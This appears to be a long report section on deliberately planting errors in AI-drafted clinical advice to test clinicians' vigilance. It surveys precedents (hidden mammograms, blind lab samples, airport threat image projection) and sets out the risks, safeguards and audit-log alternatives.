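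The closest precedent comes from a breast-screening service at a large US hospital. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 archived mammograms to the service's ordinary workload over nine months. Fifty showed a cancer, and the other 50 came from women who had stayed free of cancer for at least two years. Each test case went to only one of the 14 radiologists who read the service's scans.

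About 0.3% of the service's usual mammograms showed cancer, and the test cases raised this to about 1%. At those rates, the service would have read roughly 7,000 real mammograms over the nine months, so about one scan in 70 was a test. Nine months after the last test case, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours. They knew it was a study, and half the scans showed cancer.

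The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers and each of the other eight was found by at least one, so the tumours were visible to someone looking for them. The laboratory readers also raised false alarms on more of the healthy scans (27%, compared with 20% in the clinic), although that difference could be due to chance.

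Evans and colleagues think radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic because cancer is rare there. They acknowledge that the two settings differed in other ways, but argue that radiologists should have been more motivated when they believed the patients were real. Their result is still hard to reconcile with the finding of Gur and colleagues that radiologists performed better in the clinic than in a laboratory. In the Evans study, d', a measure of how well readers tell cancers from healthy scans, was about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, but 50 cases of each kind are too few to establish a real difference. The evidence is clearer that readers were more willing to call a scan abnormal in the laboratory.

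As safeguards, the researchers gave each test case an invented name, identity number and medical history, and blocked it from any official report. The service read scans in batches, hours or days after taking them, so no woman was waiting on site for her result. A radiologist who tried to file a final abnormal report learned that the case was a test. A radiologist who missed a cancer wasn't told, which helped keep the study hidden but left the people who most needed feedback without it.

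The hospital's ethics board had approved the study, and all 14 radiologists had agreed in writing to take part. None of them reported recognising a test case. Staff can therefore consent to hidden tests without being able to spot them, at least when the tests are well made and infrequent. A clinic that wanted to send its doctors an actor posing as a patient could ask for consent in the same way, months ahead and without giving a date.

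The radiologists could see marks from computer-aided detection software, but the study didn't test what happened when those marks were wrong. A hospital could adapt the method to test this by showing the archived scan to three groups of radiologists, one with a correct AI reading, one with an incorrect AI reading and one with no AI reading for comparison.

### Why people miss rare things

Psychologists call this pattern the low-prevalence effect. The rarer a target is, the more often people miss it when it appears. Researchers have proposed that people who rarely find a target may stop looking sooner, want stronger evidence before reporting one, or have their eyes drawn less to the features that identify it. Caution about rare events is usually sensible, as Evans and colleagues point out, but it becomes a problem when the rare event is a cancer.

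The effect is also hard to eliminate. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list remedies that failed in earlier laboratory studies. Making people wait before answering didn't eliminate the effect, and neither did showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. Having two people search produced mixed results. A clinic that disables the "send" button for a few seconds shouldn't assume that its doctors will use the time to find errors.

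Becker and colleagues had more success with planted targets, which they call probes. In one of their experiments, 81 students searched screens of letters for a rare T or O. The researchers then mixed in extra screens that always contained one of the two. For each student, one letter appeared in 80% of these extra screens and the other in 20%. On the ordinary screens, detection of the frequently planted letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. False alarms stayed below 2%, so the students hadn't simply become more willing to report a letter.

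Planted targets mostly helped people find more targets of the same kind. Similarly, students in the life-support experiment learned to watch for missed alarms but still accepted a false diagnosis. In another experiment by Becker and colleagues, eye tracking showed that students looked more often at shapes resembling a T after many planted Ts, which may explain why the benefit was so narrow.

Half the students in the letter experiment received no feedback on the planted screens, but they still got better at finding the frequently planted letter. Becker and colleagues conclude that the planted screens worked mainly by making the target seem more common. They still recommend immediate feedback, partly because without it, an overlooked target can't change someone's sense of how common the target is.

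Drills that appear once in a thousand outputs may be able to measure a department's vigilance, but they are unlikely to raise it just by making errors seem more common. Probes were far more common in Becker and colleagues' first experiment, where they made up one screen in six. If an AI system already makes dozens of dangerous mistakes per thousand drafts, no doctor would notice one more. If the system makes only one per thousand, the drill doubles the number, but a doctor who reads 20 drafts a day would still meet only about nine errors a year, planted and real together.

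The low rate makes the measurement more realistic than an experiment in which a quarter or half of the AI's advice is wrong. But because of the low-prevalence effect, doctors could miss a larger share of a better AI system's errors. In an invented example, a system's error rate falls from 7% to 1% and, because errors are now rare, doctors miss 30% of them instead of 12%. The number of errors that get past the doctors still falls, from about eight per thousand drafts to three, but someone who looked only at the miss rate would think that safety had declined. Searching an image isn't the same task as reading a letter, and neither of these studies tested whether doctors miss more errors in drafted text when errors are rarer.

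### Blind samples in laboratories

Medical laboratories have long taken proficiency tests, in which an outside body sends a sample whose contents it knows and checks the laboratory's result. Most of these tests are open, meaning the laboratory knows it is being tested. In a blind test, the sample arrives disguised as a patient's.

For *Evaluation of blood lead proficiency testing* (2001), Parsons, Reilly and colleagues sent the same blood to up to 42 certified laboratories, both openly as a test and disguised as patient samples. By the official standard, 17.7% of the lead measurements were unacceptable for the disguised samples, compared with 4.5% for the open ones. About 60% of the laboratories seemed to make a special effort with the open samples. Parsons and colleagues judged most of the differences too small to matter clinically, but a hospital that relied on the open results would have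 thought unacceptable measurements were about a quarter as common as they were.

A laboratory can use ordinary methods to do better on a test it recognises. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process*, a paper on veterinary laboratories, mentions measuring a test sample several times and reporting the average, whereas a real sample would be measured once. Some laboratories reportedly recalibrate their instruments first. A doctor who expected a drill could likewise open the full record for every message.

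US federal agencies that drug-test their staff must add blind samples equal to at least 3% of the specimens they expect to collect in a year, according to J. J. Keller's *Blind samples submitted by an agency*. Under the federal rules for nuclear sites, which FindLaw reproduces, the usual minimum is 1% of specimens or ten samples a quarter, whichever is greater, and about 60% of the blind samples must contain drugs. The 1% and 3% rates are ten and thirty times the rate that Hunter and colleagues suggest for emails. They are easier to tolerate because a blind urine sample adds one analysis to a laboratory's work, and nobody's treatment depends on the result.

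### Building a convincing fake

The fullest account of running such a scheme is *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019), which describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center sends itself invented criminal cases. A quality team separate from the laboratory sections prepares blood, drugs, fingerprints or fired bullets, invents a suspect and submits the evidence through the police property room. By 2018, the center was aiming for these cases to make up 5% of each section's monthly work.

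Police officers let the team submit requests in their names. The team tells the officer about each request, so that he or she doesn't give the test away if an analyst calls with a question. Other precautions keep invented evidence out of real investigations. The team's fingerprints go only into a local database, and the laboratory checks DNA profiles against an internal list so that invented ones don't enter the national database.

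Analysts completed 901 of these cases between September 2015 and the end of 2018 and recognised 51 as tests. In 40 of the 901, firearms examiners knew they were giving a blind second opinion. Excluding those 40, analysts recognised about 6% of the cases. The clues were often trivial. Handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer, two neighbouring analysts noticed that their drug samples were almost identical, and a crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold one. One examiner correctly identified a test because she thought the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never handled it.

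The laboratory gives a coffee-shop gift card to anyone who correctly identifies a blind case and charges $1 for a wrong guess. It does this to learn how to make better fakes, but Hundl and colleagues admit that the reward also made analysts much more aware of the scheme. If a clinic rewarded doctors for spotting drills, some might start looking for signs of a drill instead of medical errors.

Hundl and colleagues rate all 901 cases as satisfactory. This may reflect good work, but the cases may also have been fairly easy. The DNA cases, for example, each used material from a single person. The programme was still useful because it exposed two weaknesses in procedure, including a ticked box on a form that both a supervisor and an analyst had overlooked.

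The unexpected laboratory results came from mistakes by the people who prepared the tests. In one case, the quality team contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both. A drill team could make a similar mistake by planting an "error" that is sound advice for that patient and marking down the doctor who accepted it. A second clinician should check each planted error against the patient's record before the drill.

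Hundl and colleagues estimate that a laboratory would also need at least two people working full-time on blind cases. Drills for AI drafts would need no physical materials, but someone would still have to write, check and track every error.

### Prescribing errors in pharmacies

Dutch hospital pharmacies have tested their staff on mistakes much like the one in the ibuprofen draft. Beex-Oosterhuis, de Vogel and colleagues (2013), in *Detection and correct handling of prescribing errors in Dutch hospital pharmacies*, sent 57 pharmacies the medication records of invented patients. A panel of hospital pharmacists had added 40 errors to the records, including wrong doses, duplicated drugs and drugs that interact dangerously. The panel chose relevant, unambiguous errors and used national guidelines to decide beforehand how a pharmacy should handle each one.

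The pharmacists and technicians knew that the patients were invented, but were told to treat them as real and to report any errors to the investigator. They detected 59% of the errors and handled 57% correctly. If pharmacies behave like the laboratories that tested blood for lead, the figure for real prescriptions could be even lower.

Pharmacies with qualified technicians and written protocols handled somewhat more errors correctly, but the study was observational, so these pharmacies may have differed in other ways. Almost all the pharmacies used software to check prescriptions, so the 59% measures the performance of people and software together. A reliance drill would need to separate the two, for example by recording which errors triggered a software warning and whether someone dismissed it.

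Beex-Oosterhuis and de Vogel (2024) describe a version of the test in which participating pharmacies receive two invented patient cases by email every three months. No patient is harmed if a pharmacist approves a dangerous dose. The test is less realistic than daily work, because an emailed case doesn't arrive among 200 other prescriptions and the pharmacist can set aside a quiet half-hour for it. A hospital could use the same format for AI-drafted prescriptions long before it was ready to run live tests.

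### Fictional weapons at airports

Airport security comes closest to a reliance drill in one respect, because the test item appears during real work. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners who raise the alarm see a message that the weapon was fictional, and those who don't respond within a set time see a message that they missed it. Screeners who raise the alarm when no fictional weapon was added are told that too, so that nobody mistakes a real threat for a test.

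The weapon exists only on the screen, and the passenger's bag stays where it is until the screener clears it. Many countries require the system. Agence Europe (2008) reported that the European Commission had adopted performance requirements for the system in January 2008 and had described it as a way to make screeners more vigilant.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the fictional weapons. The researchers then asked 51 of the airport's screeners to rate 600 of the images. After adjusting for how they had selected the images, they found that 34% looked wrong in some way. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. Others showed a scene no attacker would create, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

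Flaws were much more common in images of loose items in a tray (65%) than in images of bags (8%). Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that the system still serves its purpose because most of the images look realistic. But screeners who learn to recognise bad fakes will score well without getting better at finding weapons, so the 88% may overstate the share of real weapons screeners would catch.

It is harder to establish whether the system improves detection. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports with the system detected more threats than airports without it, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. The airports may have differed in other ways, and the US government keeps its performance data secret.

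Managers see each airport screener's hit rate. Under EU rules, a screener who falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work. Scoring individuals is easier to defend at airports than it would be in a clinic because screeners are tested so often. At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, each stored weapon image appeared an average of 376 times in a year. In Evans and colleagues' mammography study, each radiologist saw about eight test cases in nine months, only half of them cancers, and the researchers analysed the whole practice as if it were one reader.

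### What AI-assisted care would need

The safeguards in these schemes don't all transfer to a drill on AI advice.

| Test item | What prevents harm | When staff learn of the test | What a drill on AI advice would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archived mammogram (Evans and colleagues) | Invented patient, and no official report | On filing an abnormal report | A block and a message after a normal report too |
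| Invented criminal case (Hundl and colleagues) | Limits on which databases the evidence can enter | If they correctly report a suspected test | Limits on copying to records, bills and registries |
| Invented prescription (Beex-Oosterhuis and colleagues) | Patient exists only on paper | Beforehand | Little change, if the drill is simulated |
| Fictional weapon (Riz à Porta and colleagues) | Weapon exists only on the screen | At once | Immediate return of the AI's original advice |

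The airport system and the email drill both alter information about a real person, but the fictional gun makes a safe bag look dangerous, while the ibuprofen draft makes a dangerous drug look safe. A screener who is fooled searches the bag unnecessarily unless the message stops the search. A doctor who is fooled could injure the patient if the release block failed. To copy the airports' margin of safety, a hospital would add false alarms to live AI output but never remove a true one. For example, it might put a false mark on a mammogram that two radiologists had already cleared, and stop the test before anyone called the woman back.

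That would test only whether staff act on a false alarm. Testing whether clinicians notice a missed tumour or a missing instruction to seek urgent care means showing them falsely reassuring advice. This is safer with an invented patient, as in the mammography study.

Inventing a patient for a mammogram is fairly easy, because the radiologist needs little more than the images and a short history. Inventing one for a prescribing decision is harder, because the
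medication list, test results and earlier letters would have to fit together, and the doctor might realise that nobody of that name had ever visited the clinic. The doctor might also try to phone the patient, so someone on the drill team would have to be ready to answer, just as the Houston team briefs the police officers whose names it uses. Locum doctors and large call centres, where staff rarely know the patients, would be easier to test than a village practice.

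The message also has to arrive earlier for a prescription than for a scan. A radiologist's decision takes effect when the report is filed, so the software has a single point at which to step in. A doctor on a ward may read an AI suggestion and ask a nurse for the drug before typing anything, and blocking the electronic order would not stop that request. Live drills are therefore better suited to work in which nothing happens until the clinician signs, such as batch reading of scans or routine messages, than to prescribing at the bedside.

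## How planted errors could harm patients and staff

A planted error could reach a patient even if a clinic limits its drills to work that takes effect only after a clinician signs it. The drills could also change how staff later treat AI advice and each other. The best evidence about these dangers comes from hospital simulations, where training materials and exercises have occasionally interfered with real care. Any danger that this evidence does not address remains conjecture.

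### When training material reaches a patient

The most serious documented case involves bags of fake saline. Wallcur, a company in San Diego, sold non-sterile imitation intravenous fluids for trainees to practise with on mannequins. Robyn, Hunter and colleagues describe in *Notes from the Field* how clinics came to give the fluid to patients.

On 23 December 2014, the New York State health department learned that two patients at an urgent care clinic had developed fevers while receiving the fluid. Both went to hospital and survived, though one developed sepsis and a disorder in which clots form throughout the bloodstream. The clinic had ordered the fluid from its usual medical supplier, and its staff hadn't noticed that it was for training.

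Investigators found four more New York clinics that had the bags without knowing what they were, though none had used them yet. Two facilities said that when they tried to order their regular saline, they got an electronic alert saying it was unavailable and that they should choose an alternative. The country had recently had saline shortages, but investigators had not established whether these contributed. On 30 December, Wallcur asked customers to return the bags and the US Food and Drug Administration warned clinicians not to use them. A recall began a week later.

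By then, 43 outpatient facilities in 23 states had bought the fake saline without realising it was for simulation. Ten facilities may have given it to 45 patients. By 9 February 2015, investigators had reports of adverse events in 25 people, 11 of whom went to hospital. Two patients who received the fluid died, but nobody knows whether it contributed to their deaths.

The bags closely resembled real ones. The label read "PRACTI-0.9% Sodium Chloride", and the words identifying the product as a simulation aid were less than 2 mm high. Nothing else on the bag warned staff not to give it to patients.

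Clinics received the bags through ordinary orders, not a drill, so the case can't show how often a drill would go wrong. But it does show how dangerous a fake can become when the people using it don't know it is fake. Clinic staff trusted the bags partly because they came from the usual supplier. A planted error in an AI draft would also come from a trusted source, and it would have no warning label at all, because a label would reveal the drill.

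The clinic therefore depends heavily on its release block. The doctor answering the patient on warfarin might copy the ibuprofen advice from the altered draft into a new message, which the block wouldn't stop if it covered only the altered draft itself. A colleague might also send the draft from a shared inbox that the block doesn't cover, or a software update might switch the block off. These failures are hypothetical, since Hunter and colleagues did not build or test a release block.

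The AI system could also stay altered after a drill. *Design of simulation-based medical education and advantages and disadvantages* warns that staff may put equipment back after a simulation without making it ready for real patients. If a clinic creates errors by instructing a language model to mislead the doctor and doesn't remove the instruction afterward, the model could keep giving wrong advice that nobody is tracking or blocking. Editing a single draft by hand instead avoids this risk.

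### Errors that spread through the record

A release block on email doesn't necessarily cover the patient's notes. The doctor might write "advised ibuprofen for knee pain" in the notes before trying to send the reply. The block would stop the email, but the entry would remain. A pharmacist or another doctor could later read it as a colleague's considered decision, and an AI tool that summarises notes could repeat it.

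This is conjecture, but simulation teams have a similar worry about simulated drugs ending up in real care. Brazil, Scott and colleagues (2022), in *Developing a simulation safety policy for translational simulation programs in healthcare*, describe the experience of a large Australian health service. They think this is most likely to happen just after an exercise, when a simulated drug may lie on a bench while the participants go to their debriefing. The risk increases if staff have to clear the room quickly for a real patient. Similarly, a doctor called away during a drill might leave the altered draft open and copy from it an hour later.

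*Simulation safety first* (Raemer, Hannenberg and Mullen, 2018) recommends counting medicines and supplies before and after a simulation, as surgical teams count their instruments. In a reliance drill, the investigators could likewise search the patient's notes, orders and messages for the planted advice, and end the drill only when they had removed every copy. A search for "ibuprofen" would miss a note containing "anti-inflammatory tablets", so someone would also have to read the recent entries.

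*Health and safety considerations for healthcare simulation* found that the most frequently mentioned risk, in seven of 16 articles, was contamination of real clinical areas with simulation materials. Few of the articles were empirical, so the count reflects what simulation experts worry about rather than how often contamination happens.

### Delays and false alarms

An email drill should take only a few minutes, but it could still delay urgent care. The system might select a message that looks routine but comes from a patient who is getting worse. If a phone call interrupts the doctor just as the system blocks the reply, the doctor may forget to send a corrected version, and the patient will go on waiting.

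Studies of unannounced simulations give only weak evidence about such delays. In the Canadian emergency department, more patients left without seeing a doctor after unannounced sessions than after announced ones. Truchot and colleagues think the pandemic may explain the difference. They couldn't follow up the patients who left, so nobody knows whether any came to harm.

In the same study, waits for patients in the ambulatory area rose from 1.6 hours before announced sessions to 2.7 hours afterwards. This increase is hard to link to the exercise, because participants had come in before their shifts and so few staff were taken away from patients. The waits may have risen for an unrelated reason, such as the time of day.

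Staff can also mistake a simulation for a real emergency, or the reverse. Raemer and colleagues report that a participant in one exercise phoned the hospital operator about a cardiac arrest and made up a room number in another building. The confusion took hours to sort out. In another case, an obstetrician who directed a simulation centre asked a colleague for help with two real emergencies, and the colleague came reluctantly because she thought they were exercises. These are anecdotes, so they don't show how often such mistakes happen. But doctors who know about reliance drills could similarly dismiss a surprising but correct AI warning as another test.

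People outside the exercise may also respond to it. At the Australian health service, security officers forcibly restrained an actor playing an agitated patient because nobody had told them about the simulation. Brazil and colleagues class this as a near miss.

A far more extreme case was an active shooter drill in December 2022 at the Hawthorn Center, a state psychiatric hospital for children in Michigan. Someone at the front desk announced over the speakers that two armed men were in the building. According to Michigan Public's *Michigan is paying $13M after shooter drill terrified psychiatric hospital for kids* (2024), children and staff ran for cover, texted their families and called emergency services. ClickOnDetroit's *State pays $13M settlement for unannounced active shooter drill at Northville Township* (2024) reports that the hospital had not told patients or most staff that it was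 a drill, or warned the four police agencies that responded. The state paid $13 million to settle the resulting lawsuit.

A clinic could fail to warn the people who would respond to a planted error, the same mistake made with the announcement about gunmen, though an altered email is far less frightening. A pharmacist might then spend an afternoon investigating the error, or the software supplier might shut down a working product because of it.

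### Influence that outlasts the error

A doctor may still remember a planted error after the clinic has removed it from the screen and the record. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people repeat an AI's mistakes after its suggestions stop. In three experiments, participants judged whether images of tissue showed an invented disease by deciding which of two colours filled more of the image. Some saw suggestions from a fictitious AI that were always wrong for images in which a particular colour had a narrow majority.

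The first experiment, with 169 psychology students, showed only that people followed the bad suggestions. Students who saw the suggestions misjudged an average of 2.2 of the ten images on which the AI was wrong, compared with 0.7 for students working alone. The other two experiments, with 396 volunteers from the Prolific website, tested what happened without the AI. Vicente and Matute did not select these volunteers for medical training.

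| Share of the problem images that participants misjudged | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, AI then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2, no AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3, AI then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3, no AI then AI | 7% | 37% |

In both experiments, people who had used the AI kept making its mistake when they worked without it. They also tended to repeat the mistake on new images that were half one colour and half the other, which had no right answer. Knowing the AI was fallible didn't solve the problem, since 81% of participants in the third experiment had noticed it making errors. Practising alone first also didn't protect people once the AI began advising them.

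The carry-over from a drill would probably be smaller. In the experiments, the fictitious AI made the same mistake at least ten times and nobody corrected it, whereas a drill would plant a mistake once and explain it immediately. Doctors also know far more about drug interactions than the volunteers knew about an invented disease. Still, the experiments are a reason to avoid planting the same error repeatedly and to correct any doctor who misses one. The mammography study with hidden test cases left doctors who missed errors uncorrected.

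It's less clear whether a suggestion still affects a doctor who has recognised and rejected it. The breast-imaging trainees in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* sometimes followed a wrong AI estimate when recommending care, even after classifying the image correctly. The opposite, a wrong classification with the right care recommendation, was significantly rarer, at 4.3% of evaluations. So clinicians can resist bad advice at one step and follow it at the next. But the study measured influence within a single case, so a lasting effect on later patients is conjecture.

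### Good advice that clinicians reject

Drills could also harm patients by making clinicians too suspicious of AI. Two studies show what clinicians can lose by rejecting good advice, although neither involved drills.

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear before and after seeing an AI's suggestion. The suggestion differed from their first answer in 499 assessments. When they accepted it, their final diagnosis was right 96% of the time, compared with 32% when they rejected it. Across all 1,300 assessments, 384 wrong answers became right after the AI's suggestion, and 46 right answers became wrong. With an AI this accurate, drills that made clinicians generally more reluctant to change their minds would probably do more harm than good.

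*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first answer even though the AI agreed with it. Senior staff as well as junior staff could therefore become under-reliant on AI.

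Hunter and colleagues' concern that staff might switch to unmonitored AI tools is also conjecture, but it is plausible. A doctor who resents the drills could paste a patient's message into a chatbot on a personal phone and copy the answer back. Even if the answer were good, the clinic would have no record of where it came from, and the patient's information would have left the clinic's systems. The drill results might improve, because the doctor would no longer be using the drafts that contained planted errors. A sudden fall in use of the approved tool would be a warning sign.

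### Deception, morale and reporting

Alinier and Oriot (2022), in *Simulation-based education*, argue that some deception in clinical training is ethical if participants have agreed to realistic exercises, stand to benefit, and can discuss the exercise afterwards. They acknowledge that staff don't give immediate consent to an unannounced exercise and can feel deceived. They draw on long experience of running simulations rather than on data.

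Evidence about stress is mixed. *GENESISS 2*, a review of simulations in real clinical areas, cites a study by Freund and colleagues that found no significant difference in self-reported stress between announced and unannounced training. Truchot and colleagues object that Freund's team ran both kinds of session on the same day, so staff who had an announced session in the morning could expect an unannounced one in the afternoon.

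When Truchot and colleagues interviewed 13 emergency department staff, some worried about colleagues judging them, while others were relieved to see that everyone makes mistakes. A nurse said that some staff walked away when they saw that the patient was a mannequin, to protest their working conditions. Doctors who already feel overworked could see reliance drills the same way, particularly if managers had introduced the AI to make them work faster.

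A reliance drill could damage trust in a way that a mannequin doesn't, because it puts the deception into a tool that staff use for real patients all day. Doctors might then report fewer of the AI's real mistakes. Suppose a doctor notices that a draft recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug. The doctor would have reported this before the drills began, but now assumes it's a test, corrects the dose and moves on. If the error was real, the supplier never hears about it, and other doctors keep receiving drafts with the same mistake.

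This problem would get worse as the planted errors became more realistic. A clinic could reduce it by replying to every report to say whether the error was planted or real. Doctors would then learn that many of the errors they spot are real and that reporting them is useful. There are no data on whether drills reduce reporting, so a clinic would need to count reports for several months before starting the drills.

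A clinic would also need a way to identify harm caused by the drills. The incident reporting system at Brazil and colleagues' health service had no category for simulation, so they suggest searching it for keywords. They also suggest an anonymous survey, because staff may not want to discuss some problems in person. Without a separate category for drills, a clinic could mistake a planted error that reached a patient for an error the AI made.

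### Comparing benefit with harm

An invented example shows when the benefit of drills could outweigh the risk of a planted error reaching a patient. Suppose doctors handle 10,000 AI outputs, 2% of which contain a real error, and miss 60% of these errors before the drills and 50% afterwards. The clinic plants ten errors, and its release block fails 1% of the time.

Real errors stopped = outputs × real error rate × fall in miss rate

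Planted errors let through = planted errors × miss rate × block failure rate

Doctors miss 120 of the 200 real errors without drills and 100 with them, so drills stop 20 more. Even if doctors miss 60% of the planted errors, only 10 × 0.6 × 0.01, or about 0.06, get through. The table also shows results for an AI system that makes fewer mistakes and for a clinic with no block.

| Real error rate | Release block | Real errors stopped | Planted errors let through |
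|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Fails 1% of the time | 20 | 0.06 |
| 2% | None | 20 | 6 |
| 0.1% | Fails 1% of the time | 1 | 0.06 |
| 0.1% | None | 1 | 6 |

With an accurate AI system and no block on planted errors, drills would let through six planted errors for every real one they stopped. At that rate, a block would have to catch more than about 83% of planted errors before the drills stopped more errors than they let through. The more accurate the AI, the less a clinic gains from planting errors at the same rate.

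Even a figure as small as 0.06 adds up. If 50 doctors each read 8,800 drafts a year, between two and three planted errors would get past the block annually. Drilling would also stop about 880 real errors at the 2% rate, or 44 at the 0.1% rate. But the clinic would find it much harder to justify an injury from an error it had planted than one from a mistake by the AI, whoever was legally liable.

The ten-point improvement is an assumption, and there is little evidence that any improvement would last. If 2% of outputs contained real errors and the miss rate fell by only one percentage point, drilling would stop two real errors per 10,000 outputs. If the miss rate didn't fall at all, patients would bear the risk, and the only benefit would be what the clinic learned from the results.

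The calculation also leaves out false rejections, which could change the answer. If drills led doctors to reject an additional 1% of the 9,800 correct outputs, that would add 98 false rejections, or about five for every real error stopped.

Finally, the 1% failure rate covers only messages that the block checks. If one in 20 doctors who missed a planted error also gave the advice by phone, another 0.3 planted errors would reach patients per 10,000 outputs, five times as many as would get past the block.

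### Matching safeguards to risks

Safety specialists rank safeguards by how little they depend on people behaving correctly. Removing a danger ranks highest, followed by replacing it with something safer, then adding physical or technical barriers. Rules and training rank lower because people forget them or are too busy to follow them. *Health and safety considerations for healthcare simulation* found that nearly all of its 16 sources recommended rules, procedures or training, but only three recommended technical barriers.

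Using an invented patient in a reliance drill removes most of the danger to real patients. A release block is a technical barrier, while letting doctors suspend a drill relies on their judgement at a busy moment. The table lists a suggested safeguard for each risk.

| Risk | Safeguard | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The release block fails | Use an invented patient, or hold all messages to the patient if the system loses track of the drill | A doctor gives the advice by phone, or the hold delays an urgent reply |
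| The error enters the record | Check recent notes and orders before closing the drill | A colleague acts on the note before the check |
| The drill delays urgent care | Screen messages first, and alert a second clinician if no reply goes out within a set time | Screening misses an emergency |
| Other people respond to the drill | Give on-call staff, pharmacists and the supplier a number to call to check | Someone treats a real emergency as a drill |
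| The error influences later decisions | Explain the right answer immediately, and don't repeat the same error | The doctor still remembers the wrong advice |
| Clinicians reject good advice | Track false rejections, and stop the drills if they rise | Patients lose good advice before the rise becomes clear |
| Staff turn to unmonitored AI | Explain the risks in debriefings, and watch for falling use of the approved tool | Use on personal phones stays hidden |
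| Staff feel deceived or stop reporting | Tell staff about the programme beforehand, and answer every error report | Some staff still resent the drills |

Raemer and colleagues recommend that, before a simulation starts, a team list everything that could go wrong and plan how to prevent it. A clinic could do this for drills and then have staff who know about the test try to defeat its release block using invented messages. They could copy the text into a new message, send it from a shared inbox or restart the computer halfway through. If the block held in 300 independent tests in a row, the clinic could be about 95% confident that it would fail less than 1% of the time under similar conditions.

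## Measuring reliance without planting errors

A clinic can plant no errors and still study how its staff use AI. Its record system already logs what each doctor opens, edits and sends, and its AI system already makes mistakes. Using these existing logs and mistakes avoids the risk that a planted error reaches a patient, but much of this data doesn't show whether a doctor checked the AI's advice or just accepted it.

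### Usage and override rates

The simplest measure is how often staff use what the AI offers. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed audit logs, the record system's automatic history of user actions, for 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system. Between October 2023 and August 2024, they used 19.4% of the AI's drafted replies to patients. Use rose from 12% to 20% after changes to the model's instructions, and doctors accounted for most of the increase. The system drafted a reply to every message, although 80% of messages were never answered.

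The usage rate for AI drafts depends on whether a clinic calculates it as a share of replies sent or of drafts generated. If the AI drafts replies to 1,000 messages, and staff answer 200 of them and use the draft for 40, the rate is 20% of replies but 4% of drafts.

The rate at which staff use AI drafts doesn't show whether they rely on them too much. Suppose two clinics each answer 1,000 messages, and 50 of the drafts in each clinic contain a dangerous error. Staff at the first clinic use only 200 drafts but send 30 of the dangerous ones uncorrected. Staff at the second use 900 drafts and let through five dangerous errors. The first clinic looks more cautious but sends six times as many dangerous errors. This could happen if staff chose drafts for their style. In New York, doctors preferred shorter drafts and support staff preferred more empathetic ones, but neither quality makes a draft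 correct.

A change in the rate is just as hard to interpret. The rise from 12% to 20% could mean that the drafts improved, that staff became less critical, or both.

For risk scores and alerts, the equivalent measure is the override rate, the share of recommendations that staff reject. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from prisons in Catalonia, where software predicts whether inmates will reoffend. Officials disagreed with the software only 3.2% of the time, even though just 18% of the inmates it rated as high-risk went on to reoffend. These figures suggest over-reliance but don't prove it, because most of the ratings may have been low-risk and correct, and the officials might have done no better alone.

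Even an override rate that matches the AI's error rate can hide poor judgement. If 88 of every 100 sepsis alerts are false, a nurse who dismisses 88 at random has the ideal override rate but ignores about 11 of the 12 real cases. Sánchez proposes studying override rates as a safety indicator but says they still need validation. For now, they are best used to flag sudden changes, such as a doctor who stops rejecting any of the AI's suggestions.

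### Editing and reading time

Audit logs can also show what happens after a doctor opens a draft. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 doctors at a Dutch university hospital for 16 weeks in 2024. For each of 919 replies, the doctor chose whether to start from a GPT-4 draft or a blank page. Doctors had to review a draft before sending it.

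The doctors started from the draft in 58% of replies. The final message matched at least 10% of the draft's wording in only 43% of those, or about a quarter of all replies. The researchers think some doctors may have opened the draft by mistake. The Dutch figure of 58% and the New York figure of 19.4% may therefore differ partly because the two studies defined use differently.

When doctors kept a meaningful part of the draft, a median of 86% of its words reappeared in the message they sent. This score is a poor measure of safety because it weights every word equally. In a 50-word draft to a patient on warfarin, replacing "ibuprofen" with "paracetamol" or "hello" with "hi" would leave 98% of the words unchanged.

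One of the Dutch examples shows the same problem. A patient had asked when to send a stool sample after a norovirus infection, and the draft advised waiting three weeks. The doctor changed this to four weeks, named the test and added sympathetic remarks. A word count would give more weight to the sympathy than to the change from three weeks to four. Dartmouth describes another edit that mattered more than its length suggests. An AI reply told a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea that her acid reflux drug might require changes to her diet, but a doctor asked instead whether she could be pregnant.

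Reading time is also ambiguous. The Dutch doctors who kept much of the draft took a median of 53 seconds between last opening the message and starting their reply, compared with 34 seconds for those who chose a blank page. At an ordinary reading speed, a 50-word draft takes about 13 seconds, so reading the draft may account for most of the difference. The study excluded messages that doctors viewed for more than ten minutes before replying, because they had probably been interrupted, but a few may have been looking something up. Total time was almost the same with the draft (153 seconds) as without it (157 seconds).

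Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues did not measure how many drafts contained clinical errors or how many of those errors doctors corrected, so they go too far in taking their results to imply safe use.

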